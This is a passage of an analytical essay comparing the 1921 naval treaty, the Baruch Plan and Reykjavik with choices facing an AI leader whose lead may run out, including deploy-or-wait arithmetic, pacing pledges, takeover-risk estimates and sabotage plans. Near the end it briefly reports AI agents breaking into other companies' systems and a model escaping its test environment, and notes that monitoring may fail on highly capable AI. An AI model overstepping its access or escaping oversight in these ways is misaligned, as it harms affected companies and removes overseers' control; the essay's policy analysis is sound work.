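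On the first day of the Washington Conference in 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates with a plan that named the ships each country would scrap. Under the plan, no country would build new capital ships for ten years (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921; The Spectator, *The Washington Conference*).

| Country | New ships to scrap or cancel | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
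|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

Japan would also drop eight planned ships that it had not started. The United States accepted 45% of the lost tonnage and had already spent more than $330 million on its unfinished ships.

Hughes proposed a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 for American, British and Japanese tonnage. Japan's naval planners thought they needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached much the same figure, which is why they insisted on 60%. The two sides also disagreed about the existing ratio. Hughes argued in a State Department cable to Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that Japan had closer to 50% of American strength if the count included work already done on unfinished ships. A negotiation over compute would also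 raise the question of how to count half-built data centres.

The American delegation also had intelligence from a codebreaking bureau run by Herbert Yardley, which had solved the cipher that the Japanese delegates used. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) credits the bureau's work with helping American negotiators hold Japan to its minimum position.

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% but needed concessions in return. *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record by Pell, quotes the minutes of a meeting at which Kato asked how he could justify the ratio to his own people. He wanted a freeze on Pacific bases and permission to keep the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just entered service. Japan got both. The freeze covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, and it left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little by agreeing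 to it, because he did not expect Congress to pay for major bases there in peacetime. To offset the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two, and each then scrapped older ones.

Both followers were short of money. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and its prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared a contest with the United States, which had "the greatest resources in the world". He also worried that the Americans might demand harsh terms for repaying Britain's war debts. The deal promised Britain equality with the United States in capital ships and did not limit the number of cruisers it could use to protect its trade routes. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of all government spending.

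The final text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each in the long term, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. Each of the three main powers had to disable most of its surplus ships within six months and finish scrapping them within 18. There were no inspectors, but members told one another when they started and finished a replacement ship, and a battleship was hard to hide during the years it took to build.

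The treaty took effect in August 1923 and lasted until the end of 1936. It capped the size of cruisers and their guns but not the number of cruisers, so competition shifted to them. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits. When another in London agreed on them in 1930, opponents of the treaty in the Japanese navy began to challenge it. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system altogether. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the treaty as prime minister, opposed the new naval spending, and rebellious soldiers murdered him in 1936. Japan then secretly built the world's largest battleships, and in December 1941 it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

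American officials were disappointed with the treaty before it expired. In the 1936 memorandum, the diplomat Norman Davis complained that the United States had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability and got "extreme political instability" instead. But an admiral at the same meeting pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. Under the treaty, the United States had mostly given up advantages that Congress would not have paid for, and in return a battleship race was stopped for more than a decade.

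### Atomic bombs: the Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had tested its first in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the lead was about four years, although nobody knew that in 1946. Using the bomb had helped to shorten the lead. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project.

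Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American offer. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and would license and inspect the rest (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. In return, every other country would give up the chance to build its own. The Soviet Union answered within days with a proposal to ban the bomb first.

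The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on whether American disarmament or international control should come first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after the matching stage of control was in place. Soviet diplomats replied that talks could not be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce everyone else. The American plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet Union would have had no remedy if Washington then changed its mind. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

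Moving in small steps would not have solved the whole problem, because a country can scrap its battleships but not its scientists' knowledge. At the end of the process, the United States would still have had scientists who had built a bomb, and the Soviet Union, if it had kept its word, would not.

The veto caused a second dispute. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. This demand was a late addition. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the government report on which he based his plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland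 abstaining. Moscow could rely on only one other country out of 12, so it had reason to want to keep its veto. Baruch also gained little by insisting, because if a great power had broken the agreement, the others could hardly have punished it without risking a war, whatever the voting rules.

### Was the Baruch Plan a sincere offer?

*The Baruch Plan*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study for the US Congress, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control. A 2026 online essay, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes it less generously, as intrusive inspections in exchange for "a pinky promise" that the United States would eventually disarm.

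Zaidi and Dafoe find evidence for both views. Influential Americans seriously considered giving up the monopoly, and some hard-headed officials supported international control. But much of this support was "tenuous and cynical", and by mid-1946, when Baruch spoke, the administration had given up whatever hope it had. The offer therefore seems to have been sincere at first but largely a formality by the time the Soviet Union received it.

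The Soviet side may have been no more sincere. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* introduces Soviet documents showing that Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviets had a bomb project under way, so delay suited them. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Better terms on sequence or the veto might not have changed the outcome.

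Talks on international control of atomic energy dragged on until the Soviet test in 1949 ended the American monopoly on the bomb. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and by the time the General Assembly approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five countries had the bomb.

### Missile defence: Reykjavik, 1986

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. When he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik in October 1986, no such shield existed. The United States was ahead in much of the relevant technology, but neither side knew how long a working system would take to build or how quickly the other could copy it.

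Reagan described his offer the next day in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, 1986). The United States would continue its research and let Soviet observers watch the tests. If the missile defence worked, both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles, and the United States would then share its benefits. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) records the last American proposal. Both countries would stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, for ten years while continuing the research and testing it allowed. They would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate all ballistic missiles by 1996.

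Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the promise to share SDI seriously. The United States would not even let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, advanced machine tools or milking machines, he said, so sharing SDI would amount to a second American revolution. His inference from past behaviour was sound. A government that refuses to sell a follower ordinary technology will struggle to persuade that follower that it will share its most sensitive technology later.

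The timing gave Gorbachev another reason for doubt. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, years before there was anything to share, and could not bind his successors. The Soviet Union would have given up its missiles before it found out whether a later president would honour the promise. A shield that only one side had would also be dangerous even if it let some missiles through, because it might stop the few that the other side had left after a surprise attack.

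Gorbachev therefore asked Reagan to confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years, a limit he could rely on from the start. Reagan refused because he thought this would kill the programme. In the later explanations that Klein quotes, Reagan wrote in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," and Gorbachev said he would not accept an arms race in space while eliminating weapons on Earth.

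A slightly later meeting might have gone differently. By 30 October, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research, according to the National Security Archive. But the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his aides. American documents also show that the US military opposed abolishing ballistic missiles and estimated that replacing them with conventional forces would be hugely expensive. So Reagan might not have been able to deliver even the part of the offer that Gorbachev believed.

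Gorbachev did accept on-site inspections at the talks, which the United States had long demanded. Wikipedia's *Reykjavík Summit* reports that many participants and observers credit the meeting with making possible the December 1987 treaty that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles. That treaty did not depend on any promise to share technology. The SDI programme ended in 1993 without producing the shield, so the United States had turned down deep Soviet cuts to protect a lead that was worth much less than either side had thought. Supporters of SDI can reply that Gorbachev offered those cuts because he feared the programme.

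### Why the naval offer succeeded

Britain and Japan accepted the American offer in 1921 because the terms suited them. Sincerity does not explain the difference in outcome. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not "for a moment believe" that either country would accept, and expected the offer to put the blame for failure on them.

The timing of the exchange better explains why the naval treaty succeeded and the offers of 1946 and 1986 failed. The treaty gave the three main powers the same 18 months, counted from the day it took effect, to scrap most of their surplus ships, and each could see the others doing it. In 1946 one side would have had to expose itself first, and in 1986 Reagan offered to share a missile defense system that did not yet exist. An American offer to idle a counted number of AI chips while China did the same would follow Hughes's example. A promise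 to share superintelligence once an American company has built it would look more like Reagan's offer.

The followers also had different prospects. Britain and Japan expected to fall further behind in a race they could not afford, so equality or a fixed second place was better than the likely alternative. Stalin could expect to have his own bomb within some years, and a follower that expects to catch up has less reason to sign. Japan also got safer home waters in return for accepting a lower ratio, while Baruch offered the Soviet Union no comparable advantage.

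Other differences between the cases could explain the outcomes equally well. Maurer emphasises that public opinion and newspapers pushed all three governments towards a deal in 1921, whereas Stalin faced no such pressure. The naval treaty covered ships that admirals had used for decades, while the other two offers concerned technologies that were new or did not exist. With one success and two failures, almost any feature that sets 1921 apart will seem to explain the result. The cases are not independent, since the United States led in all three and faced the same rival in both failures. Whether the naval treaty counts as a success is also a matter of judgement, given how it ended.

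Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise studying how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, and relying less on the outcome. By that standard, Kato's question about how to justify the 60% ratio at home is one of the more useful pieces of evidence. Any Chinese leader who agreed to stay behind in AI would have to answer the same question.

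## What can a leader do if its lead runs out before alignment is verified?

A rival may catch up while the leader is still negotiating or after all its offers have failed. By then, the leader may have a very capable AI system whose alignment is unverified, meaning that the evidence that it pursues its developers' intended aims is not strong enough to act on. The leader can deploy the system anyway, for customers or in its own research, or hold it back for more safety work and risk a less careful rival deploying one first.

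### Deploy or wait

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the leader deploys now, and *a*′ the lower risk if it does more safety work and is still first. A rival arrives first with probability *q*, and the rival's system carries a risk *b*. Waiting then has a total risk of

(1 − *q*)*a*′ + *qb*.

Waiting is less risky than deploying now as long as *q*, the chance that the rival arrives first, is below (*a* − *a*′)/(*b* − *a*′). If *a* is 0.30, *a*′ is 0.15 and *b* is 0.50, the limit is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. The leader should wait if the rival has a 30% chance of arriving first, because waiting then carries a risk of 25.5%, compared with 30% for deploying now. If the rival's chance is 60%, waiting carries a risk of 36% and the leader should deploy.

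| Change to the example | Waiting is safer if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Safety work achieves little (*a*′ = 0.25) | 0.20 |
| Safety work achieves a lot (*a*′ = 0.05) | 0.56 |
| The rival is reckless (*b* = 0.90) | 0.20 |
| The rival's system is as risky as the leader's is now (*b* = 0.30) | 1 (always safer) |

The length of the wait matters too. Suppose safety work halves the leader's risk every six months, and a rival that has not yet caught up has a 5% chance of doing so each month. Waiting six months lowers the total risk from 30% to about 24%. Waiting longer raises it again, because by then most of the danger comes from the rival, and waiting more than about 16 months is riskier than deploying at once.

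The formula also assumes that only the first deployment matters. If the rival will eventually deploy its own system anyway, at the same 50% risk, deploying now leaves a 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% chance of avoiding both dangers. Waiting raises that chance to 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5%, regardless of who deploys first. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the leader using its system to stop or contain the rival's, which is dangerous when nobody has verified the aims of the leader's system.

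### How doubtful the numbers are

Even people who have worked on the question together disagree about *a*. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the six *AI 2040* co-authors' estimates of the chance that misaligned AI takes over if a leading company spends part of its lead on safety. Two put it at roughly 70%, two at about 50%, one at about a third and one at about 20%.

*a*′ depends on what a few months of safety work can achieve. Amodei expects a lot from an extra year or two. Lifland does not think developers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up safety research. If Lifland is right, a short wait leaves *a*′ close to *a*.

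*q* depends on which rival the leader has in mind. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* puts the lead over China at six to nine months. If one company waited six months by itself, an American competitor would very probably pass it. If the US government made all the American companies wait, the nearest rival would be Chinese, and *q* would be much lower for the same six months.

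The rival's risk, *b*, usually includes both a technical and a political judgement. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which would make *b* high for a Chinese system even if it were perfectly obedient. Bauschard finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks why Americans expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. An estimate that counts a rival's abuse of power in *b* should also count the leader's own in *a*, but American estimates seldom do.

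### When both sides reason this way

Suppose two companies are level, and each puts the risk from its own system at 30% and from the other's at 50%. If each expects the other to hold back, so that *q* is 0.2, waiting carries a risk of 22%, which is lower than the 30% from deploying, and both wait. If each expects the other to rush, so that *q* is 0.8, waiting carries a risk of 43%, and both deploy. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, as in the stag hunt.

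Each company rushes because it believes it is more careful than the other and that its own system is therefore less dangerous. They cannot both be right. If both systems actually carry a 30% risk, then *b* equals *a*, and each company would be safer waiting, whatever the other did. The AI Futures Project suspects that the chief executives of the leading American companies understand the danger and carry on "perhaps because they think they are the lesser evil".

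An outside auditor could in principle correct that mistake between companies by testing both systems to the same standard. Governments are harder to help because Washington and Beijing may each fear the other's victory for political reasons, in which case both can have a high *b* without being wrong about the technology.

### Deploying with safeguards

A leader that deploys can restrict and monitor what its system does, so that misbehaviour does less damage. Amodei argues that the risks depend on such choices. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, which is a reason to deploy it early.

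Safeguards lower *a*, which weakens the case for waiting. If they cut the leader's risk from 30% to 22%, with the other numbers unchanged, waiting is safer only while *q* is below 0.20. A leader that overrates its safeguards will therefore deploy too soon.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes plans for leaders with little time. A company with a lead of two to nine months would use the time for alignment work, then hand further work to AI systems it has made reasonably trustworthy, even if the result is "janky". With less support from management, a small internal team would do what it could with limited compute. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on these two cases, and estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7%, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75% if nobody makes a serious effort.

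The AI Futures Project's main objection, by Hamamoto's account, is that safety teams could not do enough in a few months, because they are understaffed and hurried and tend to overrate their own results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Safeguards also work better on some systems than on others. Monitoring can catch a model whose tricks people understand, but in the *AI 2040* scenario it begins to reach its limits once AI matches top human experts.

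### Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads

In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed its conditions for delaying a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

This is close to the deploy-or-wait calculation. With a long lead, *q* is small and waiting is safer, but without one, Anthropic would only be letting another developer go first. A promise to wait regardless of competitors would also be hard to believe, since investors and staff would press the company to break it as soon as a rival caught up.

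But the promise lapses when the lead is small, which is when races are most dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and Anthropic's policy lets the company do the same. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If every company adopted the policy, it would restrain at most one at a time, because two companies tied for the lead would both be free to carry on, as would everyone behind them.

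Anthropic could close part of the gap by also delaying whenever its closest rivals verifiably do the same. Its research institute has said the company would expect to do this. That would not cover the case in which Anthropic has no lead and nobody else will stop.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives", and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic had just faced those incentives when it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

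### What the delays of November 2026 buy

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that it is "very substantial" given how close the race is.

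Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Such a law would slow recursive self-improvement, because each generation of AI would start work on the next one later.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time several such measures would gain.

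| Measure | Median delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90 day wait | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
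| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself |

The first five estimates come from Lifland, who thinks the first is slightly too low. A six-week delay gains only a few days because research continues in the meantime, and the model that starts training in January will benefit from whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned by then. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it applies throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A wait gains more time before the later milestone because it applies again to each new model on the way.

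The last estimate, an extra year, comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Under their proposal, companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the figures, and most of the compute now used for capabilities research would go to customers and safety work. In their example, that research takes 64% of a company's compute before the change. They doubt that the extra year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

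Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level of capability, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. The real gain would be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

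Lifland views the wait more favorably than the delay, partly because the wait gives companies practice. A company that has learned to keep its newest model out of its own research for 14 days could do so for 90 if a law required it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which these estimates leave out. This shift could lower *a*′ without using up any of the lead.

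### Stopping, alone or to open talks

Häggström wants developers to stop until they know how far they can safely go. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he would continue until someone shows that it can't be done safely. The two therefore disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof.

A leader that stops for good leaves the decision to its rivals, and Gan found that restraint by one side can even raise the global risk. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) argues that the lead would be lost permanently. The United States could always catch up with Soviet missiles by building more of them, he says, but a country with better AI uses it to build better AI still. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says that a country that falls behind may never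 catch up, because its rival's technology keeps improving. Brose's argument is strongest when AI is doing most of the research, but that is also when people are most likely to lose control of it, so the assumption raises both *a* and *b*.

A company that stops could still help its most careful competitor, as OpenAI once offered to do in its stop-and-assist pledge. In the example, help that cut the rival's risk from 50% to 30% would make waiting safer at any value of *q*.

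Amodei's second essay rarely mentions international coordination, and Lifland infers from this that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees, so would pause American research to open talks.

The main weakness of this plan is that it may not leave enough time to negotiate. The naval treaty of 1922 took effect about 21 months after Charles Evans Hughes made his offer, even though the two governments he was dealing with wanted to save money. If a pause had to end within six to nine months, China could keep negotiating until the lead was gone. The United States could reduce this problem by announcing in advance when it would resume research and what would persuade it to wait longer.

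### Plan B: only as fast as necessary

If the talks failed, Lifland would switch to what the AI Futures Project calls Plan B, which is to advance only as fast as needed to stay ahead of China while trying to slow China down. In the formula, this means the leader moves just fast enough to keep *q* low and uses the rest of its lead to reduce *a*′.

The version in *AI 2040* relies on sabotage. As Hamamoto describes it, the president merges the main American AI companies into one project and forms a coalition whose members get access to frontier AI. Other countries ask how they can check that the project is safe but get no satisfying answer. Cyberattacks on Chinese projects lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

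Lifland has compared the group's plans, using estimates that assume the United States attempts each one from early 2029. The estimated time runs from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Time available | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed (D) | About 1 year | 25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety (C) | About 1.1 years | 40% |
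| Domestic regulation and export controls (C+) | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| Sabotage China and spend the lead on safety (B) | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Verified slowdown with China (A) | About 6 years | 72% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Taken at face value, they are a strong argument against sabotage, which raises the chance of avoiding a takeover only five percentage points above what domestic regulation achieves and brings a serious risk of war. They also suggest that effort on safety matters as much as time. A leading company that uses part of its lead for safety gains barely a month compared with racing at full speed, but its chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 15 percentage points.

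The group has "complicated feelings" about Plan B, and fears that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. A leader that wants to go only slightly faster than its rival also has to know how fast the rival is going. If its intelligence is wrong by three months, it either loses the race or gives up three months it could have spent on safety work. A rival under attack will also hide its progress, which makes its speed harder to estimate.

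### Protecting the lead

Better security lengthens a lead without making the leader's AI more dangerous. Parrack calls the American lead illusory if China can catch up overnight by distilling American models or stealing their weights. Parrack also notes that frontier companies are not on track to protect themselves from a determined government.

The simplified version of Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much time security can gain a leader. In it, a follower six months behind makes 80% of its progress by copying, and needs about 12 months to catch a leader that stops. The follower would need about 16.5 months if the leader halved the rate of copying on the day it stopped, and 30 months if the leader ended copying altogether. No company could end copying altogether, but even halving it would gain about four and a half months, far more than Anthropic's delays do. Part of the value of a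 six-week delay may therefore come from the security work Anthropic does during it.

Export controls slow the part of a follower's progress that comes from its own research, but they take too long to work to help a leader whose lead will run out in three months.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack, who works at the research group Forethought, takes it as given that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether it would cost the United States its position. The argument rests on the nine-to-one American advantage in compute, which Parrack counts as a lead of several years. (The Hoover Institution puts the ratio at about seven to one.)

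Research speeds up more slowly than compute grows. Parrack estimates that when a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart have equally good models, the American company's 3.5-fold compute advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. The American company could match its counterpart's pace with about 29% of its own compute. If it put twice as much compute into research as the Chinese company did, using 57% of its own, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% left for safety, security and customers.

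Parrack's second argument is about using AI rather than improving it. Suppose China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that amount. The United States would have 8.5 units of compute left for every 0.5 in China, or 17 times as much, for running AI workers and defending against attacks. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States would be running far more copies.

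One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs apart. If each of five American companies had 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project, each would do research about 1.3 times as fast, assuming research speed grows with the square root of compute. That is still a lead, but it would leave little room to slow down.

Another objection is that export controls might fail. In Rhodium Group's most pessimistic case for 2030, the United States has only three times as much compute as China. Five separate American companies would then each have less compute than a pooled Chinese project, so they could slow down and still stay ahead only if they pooled their chips too. The argument for pacing is therefore also an argument for strict export controls, which Beijing would see as hostile.

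The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The harm would depend on how much a better model speeds up research. A company that is three months behind but works 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. But if being three months ahead made China's research more than 1.9 times as fast as before, the gap would grow and Brose would be right. Nobody has measured that effect for a whole research programme, so a prudent government would keep some of its lead in models rather than rely on chips alone.

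The argument is much less useful to a company deciding by itself. Anthropic's American competitors also have enormous numbers of chips, and they would not hold any back because Anthropic was being cautious.

### Handing the decision to government

A government can make all domestic companies wait, so none has to fear being overtaken by another. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block the training, internal use and release of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and the order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gives him reason to. Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still rather trust the government than let companies judge their own work.

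The government would then need a rule. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that the ideal rule would probably be a limit on risk, though it would take more preparation than the alternatives. Independent assessors with employee-level access to each company would estimate the risk. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of about 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together create a 40% risk in about 17 months. They admit that this risk is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They chose the 1% limit by asking how low the United States could push the risk while staying ahead of China, and would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules.

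A limit on risk rewards a company for making its models safer, but it depends on assessors who can resist pressure, and a hostile official could use it to punish one company. Limits on compute are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company, and by December Lifland preferred them for the time being. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies could be required to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. But a fixed share gains most of its time early, when AI is weaker, and less near the end, when extra time matters most.

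Government control does not change the contest with China. Officials would still have to choose between deploying and waiting, with a smaller *q* and probably a higher *b*. They would also control the country's strongest AI, which is dangerous in itself.

### Publishing evidence of danger

A leader that is about to lose its lead can still tell its rivals what it has learned. It has usually seen the most capable models first, so it may have evidence of danger that nobody else has. If publishing that evidence made a rival careful enough to cut *b* from 0.50 to 0.35, the leader in the example could safely wait even if *q* were as high as 0.75.

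There is some sign that disclosing risks can influence rivals. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken into other companies' systems came shortly before the employees' petition and helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. Amodei has long counted on this kind of influence. He argues that publishing safety methods and detailed analyses of risk puts pressure on competitors through the public and the people they want to hire. He adds that the leading company can exert the most pressure, which is a reason to publish before the lead runs out.

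Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results from the compute they reserve for safety. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities research would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the published research less relevant to the models that use those methods.

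Evidence of danger can also give away secrets. A full account of how a model escaped its test environment may help an attacker and show a rival what the model can do. The rival may also doubt the evidence. Chinese experts have already described American calls for a slowdown as a way of containing China, and a warning from a company that is losing its lead will look even more self-serving. A leader could address that suspicion by letting outsiders, including Chinese researchers, repeat the experiment on an open-weight model they already have.
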